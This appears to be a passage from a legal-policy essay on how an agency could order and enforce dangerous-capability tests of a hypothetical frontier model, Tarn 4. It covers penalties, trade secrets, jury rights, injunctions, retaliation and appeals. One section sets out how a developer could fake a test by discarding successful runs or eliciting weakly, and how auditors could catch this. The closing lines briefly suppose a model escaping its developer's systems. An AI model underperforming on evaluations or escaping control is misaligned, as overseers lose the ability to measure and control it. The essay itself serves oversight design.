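Penalties for refusing a testing order must not be so heavy that a developer dares not challenge the order in court. The Supreme Court has recognized since *Ex parte Young* (1908) that such penalties can violate due process. A statute should therefore stop daily fines from building up while a developer pursues a reasonable challenge.

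### Trade secrets

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned test data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given EPA. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets in the data were property, so the government might owe compensation for disclosing them. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted when the law did not promise secrecy. But between 1972 and 1978 the law promised to protect data marked as trade secrets, and breaking that promise could be a taking. Even then, Monsanto could only seek payment afterwards and could not block the disclosure.

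An agency can use this ruling by stating, before the developer submits anything, what it will publish and what it will keep confidential. Under TSCA, for example, EPA can publish the results of ordered health and safety studies but not details that reveal how a company makes the chemical. In its October 2024 order, EPA warned that it might reject a report if the company blacked out most of it. In the Tarn Labs order, the agency already states what it will publish, but it should also promise to keep the company's prompts and tools confidential.

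The developer's best reply is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about the sale of hazardous substances. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like a hazardous product, such as a pesticide, or an ordinary one, such as raisins. A model that can break into networks seems fairly clearly hazardous, but the answer is less clear for a model that nobody has yet shown to be dangerous.

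### Fines without a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not use its in-house tribunal to fine a hedge fund manager for fraud. The manager had a right to a jury because the case resembled an ordinary fraud suit. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let the government impose workplace safety fines without a jury.

An agency might be able to fine a developer in its own proceedings for refusing to run an ordered test, but need a jury to fine it for faking the results. Refusal looks more like a workplace safety violation, because traditional law had no such offence, while faking results looks more like fraud.

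Appeals courts soon disagreed about how far *Jarkesy* reaches. In 2025 the Fifth Circuit threw out a $57 million fine that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had imposed on AT&T over the sale of customers' location data. The Second and D.C. Circuits upheld similar fines against Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, reasoning that those companies could have had a jury trial if they had refused to pay and waited for the government to sue. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute, so anyone designing fines for AI developers should start with that case.

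A cautious legislature would make the agency seek fines in federal court from the beginning. This would be slower, but it wouldn't delay the test, because the court can decide on the fine long after the results are due.

### When a developer refuses

Tarn Labs can easily afford the test, so it would probably refuse only if it feared the result. The fine has to exceed what the company gains by hiding that result, which may be far more than the test costs. TSCA's basic civil penalty is $37,500 per violation before adjustment for inflation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A year of refusal would cost about $13.7 million, which a frontier developer might treat as a business expense. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, and the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing access.

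An injunction is better suited to getting the test done. TSCA lets the government ask a federal judge to order a company to comply, and an AI statute could do the same. A company that ignored the judge would be in contempt and could face fines that rise until it obeyed. Before ordering compliance, the judge would have to consider whether the agency's order was lawful, and so would also decide many of the objections above.

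The strongest threat is the one pesticide makers face, which is losing the right to sell their product. Congress could create a limited version for AI by barring a developer from releasing a model until it has filed a valid test report, regardless of the score. This would work on Tarn Labs only before it published the weights. It would also invite another free speech challenge, because a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. But weights are numbers that no human can read as a program, and no appeals court seems to have decided whether publishing them is speech.

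The agency could also run the test itself. Before release, it would need the power to demand access to the model. Once Tarn Labs published the weights, the agency could download them and finish the test within days. That would be too late to influence the release but soon enough to warn network operators.

Finally, the agency could announce in advance that it will treat Tarn 4 as able to take over a weakly defended network unless it receives a valid report. If none arrived, it could issue the warning on that assumption without waiting for a court, and Tarn Labs would gain little from staying silent. The warning should state that the developer did not provide results, since readers would otherwise assume that someone had tested the model.

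### When a developer runs the test badly

Dishonest compliance is harder to deal with than refusal because the agency may not notice it. Suppose Tarn 4 succeeds in 10% of runs. Tarn Labs could run the exercise about 333 times, discard the 33 or so successes as software errors, and report 300 failures. The extra runs would cost a few thousand dollars.

The agency can prevent most of this by issuing numbered copies of the practice network and making Tarn Labs account for every one, including those that crashed. Computing bills would show whether the company ran many more attempts than it reported. EPA's October 2024 order usefully requires the companies to include negative results and all departures from the protocol in their final report, and to tell EPA about any departure within 72 hours of discovering it.

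The 30 runs that the agency repeats would also help expose a large deception, but they would probably miss a small one. If the true success rate were 10%, the agency would see at least one success about 96% of the time. If it were 1%, that would fall to about 26%.

Repeating the runs with the same prompts and tools can't expose weak elicitation, because the agency would be copying the developer's lack of effort. The agency could have Tarn Labs run a second, well-studied model through the same set-up. If that model normally succeeds in 30% of runs, it has less than a one in 1,000 chance of failing 20 times in a row. Twenty failures would suggest that the prompts or tools were poor, or at least that they suited Tarn 4 but not the other model.

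The agency's own testers could also spend a few days trying to improve on Tarn Labs' result. If they got a much higher score, Tarn Labs would have to explain why it had not. The agency could compare the report with what the company tells investors and customers, since a developer that advertises its model as an expert at finding security flaws would have trouble defending a score of zero.

If the testing is poor because of an honest mistake, the agency should reject the report and order a repeat at the developer's expense. A developer that knowingly lies to a federal agency about something important commits a crime under a general federal law, and the people responsible can go to prison for up to five years. Proving that someone tested badly on purpose would be much harder than proving that they deleted successful runs, so the order should specify the required level of effort as precisely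 as possible.

### Orders as punishment

An agency that can act quickly against a named company can also use that power to punish a critic. One test of Tarn 4 would not do much harm, but repeated orders, each issued just before a release, or a selective leak of the results could do a great deal.

In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Anthropic's similar retaliation claim against the Pentagon in 2026 had mixed results in court.

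A company that alleges retaliation generally has to show that its speech was a reason for the government's action. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway. Detailed public reasons help an agency that acted honestly defend itself, and they make it harder to invent an excuse later. The agency should also list comparable models and explain why it has or hasn't ordered the same test for each. Four House members asked the Commerce Department for essentially the same explanation of its export-control letter to Anthropic.

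### A fast appeal

TSCA gives companies 60 days to challenge a test order, twice as long as Tarn Labs has to finish its test. The solvent makers sued in May 2022 and won in July 2024. In 2026 Anthropic released a new version of Fable about every 11 weeks. At that pace, about ten versions would have come out during the solvent makers' lawsuit.

Courts can rule faster when they have to. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the TikTok case on December 18, 2024 and ruled on January 17, 2025, two days before the law took effect. An AI statute could set a one-week deadline for developers' objections and a target of three more weeks for a judge's ruling.

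In the meantime, the developer could run the test but keep the results sealed until the judge ruled. If the judge found the order lawful, the agency would get the results on time. If not, the agency would never see them and would repay the cost of the test. This works because an AI test is cheap and doesn't damage the model. It would not suit a stop order, which harms the company from the first day.

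### An expiry date

A test order should end when the agency accepts the report, and any duty to retest should have a fixed time limit, such as the 18 months in the Tarn Labs order. To require more tests after that, the agency would have to issue a new order with new reasons.

These safeguards would add little delay. Writing proper reasons takes about a week, and the appeal would run alongside the test. The agency could keep most of these safeguards even in an emergency. If a model has just escaped from its developer's systems, the agency can explain in a page what happened and what it needs to know.
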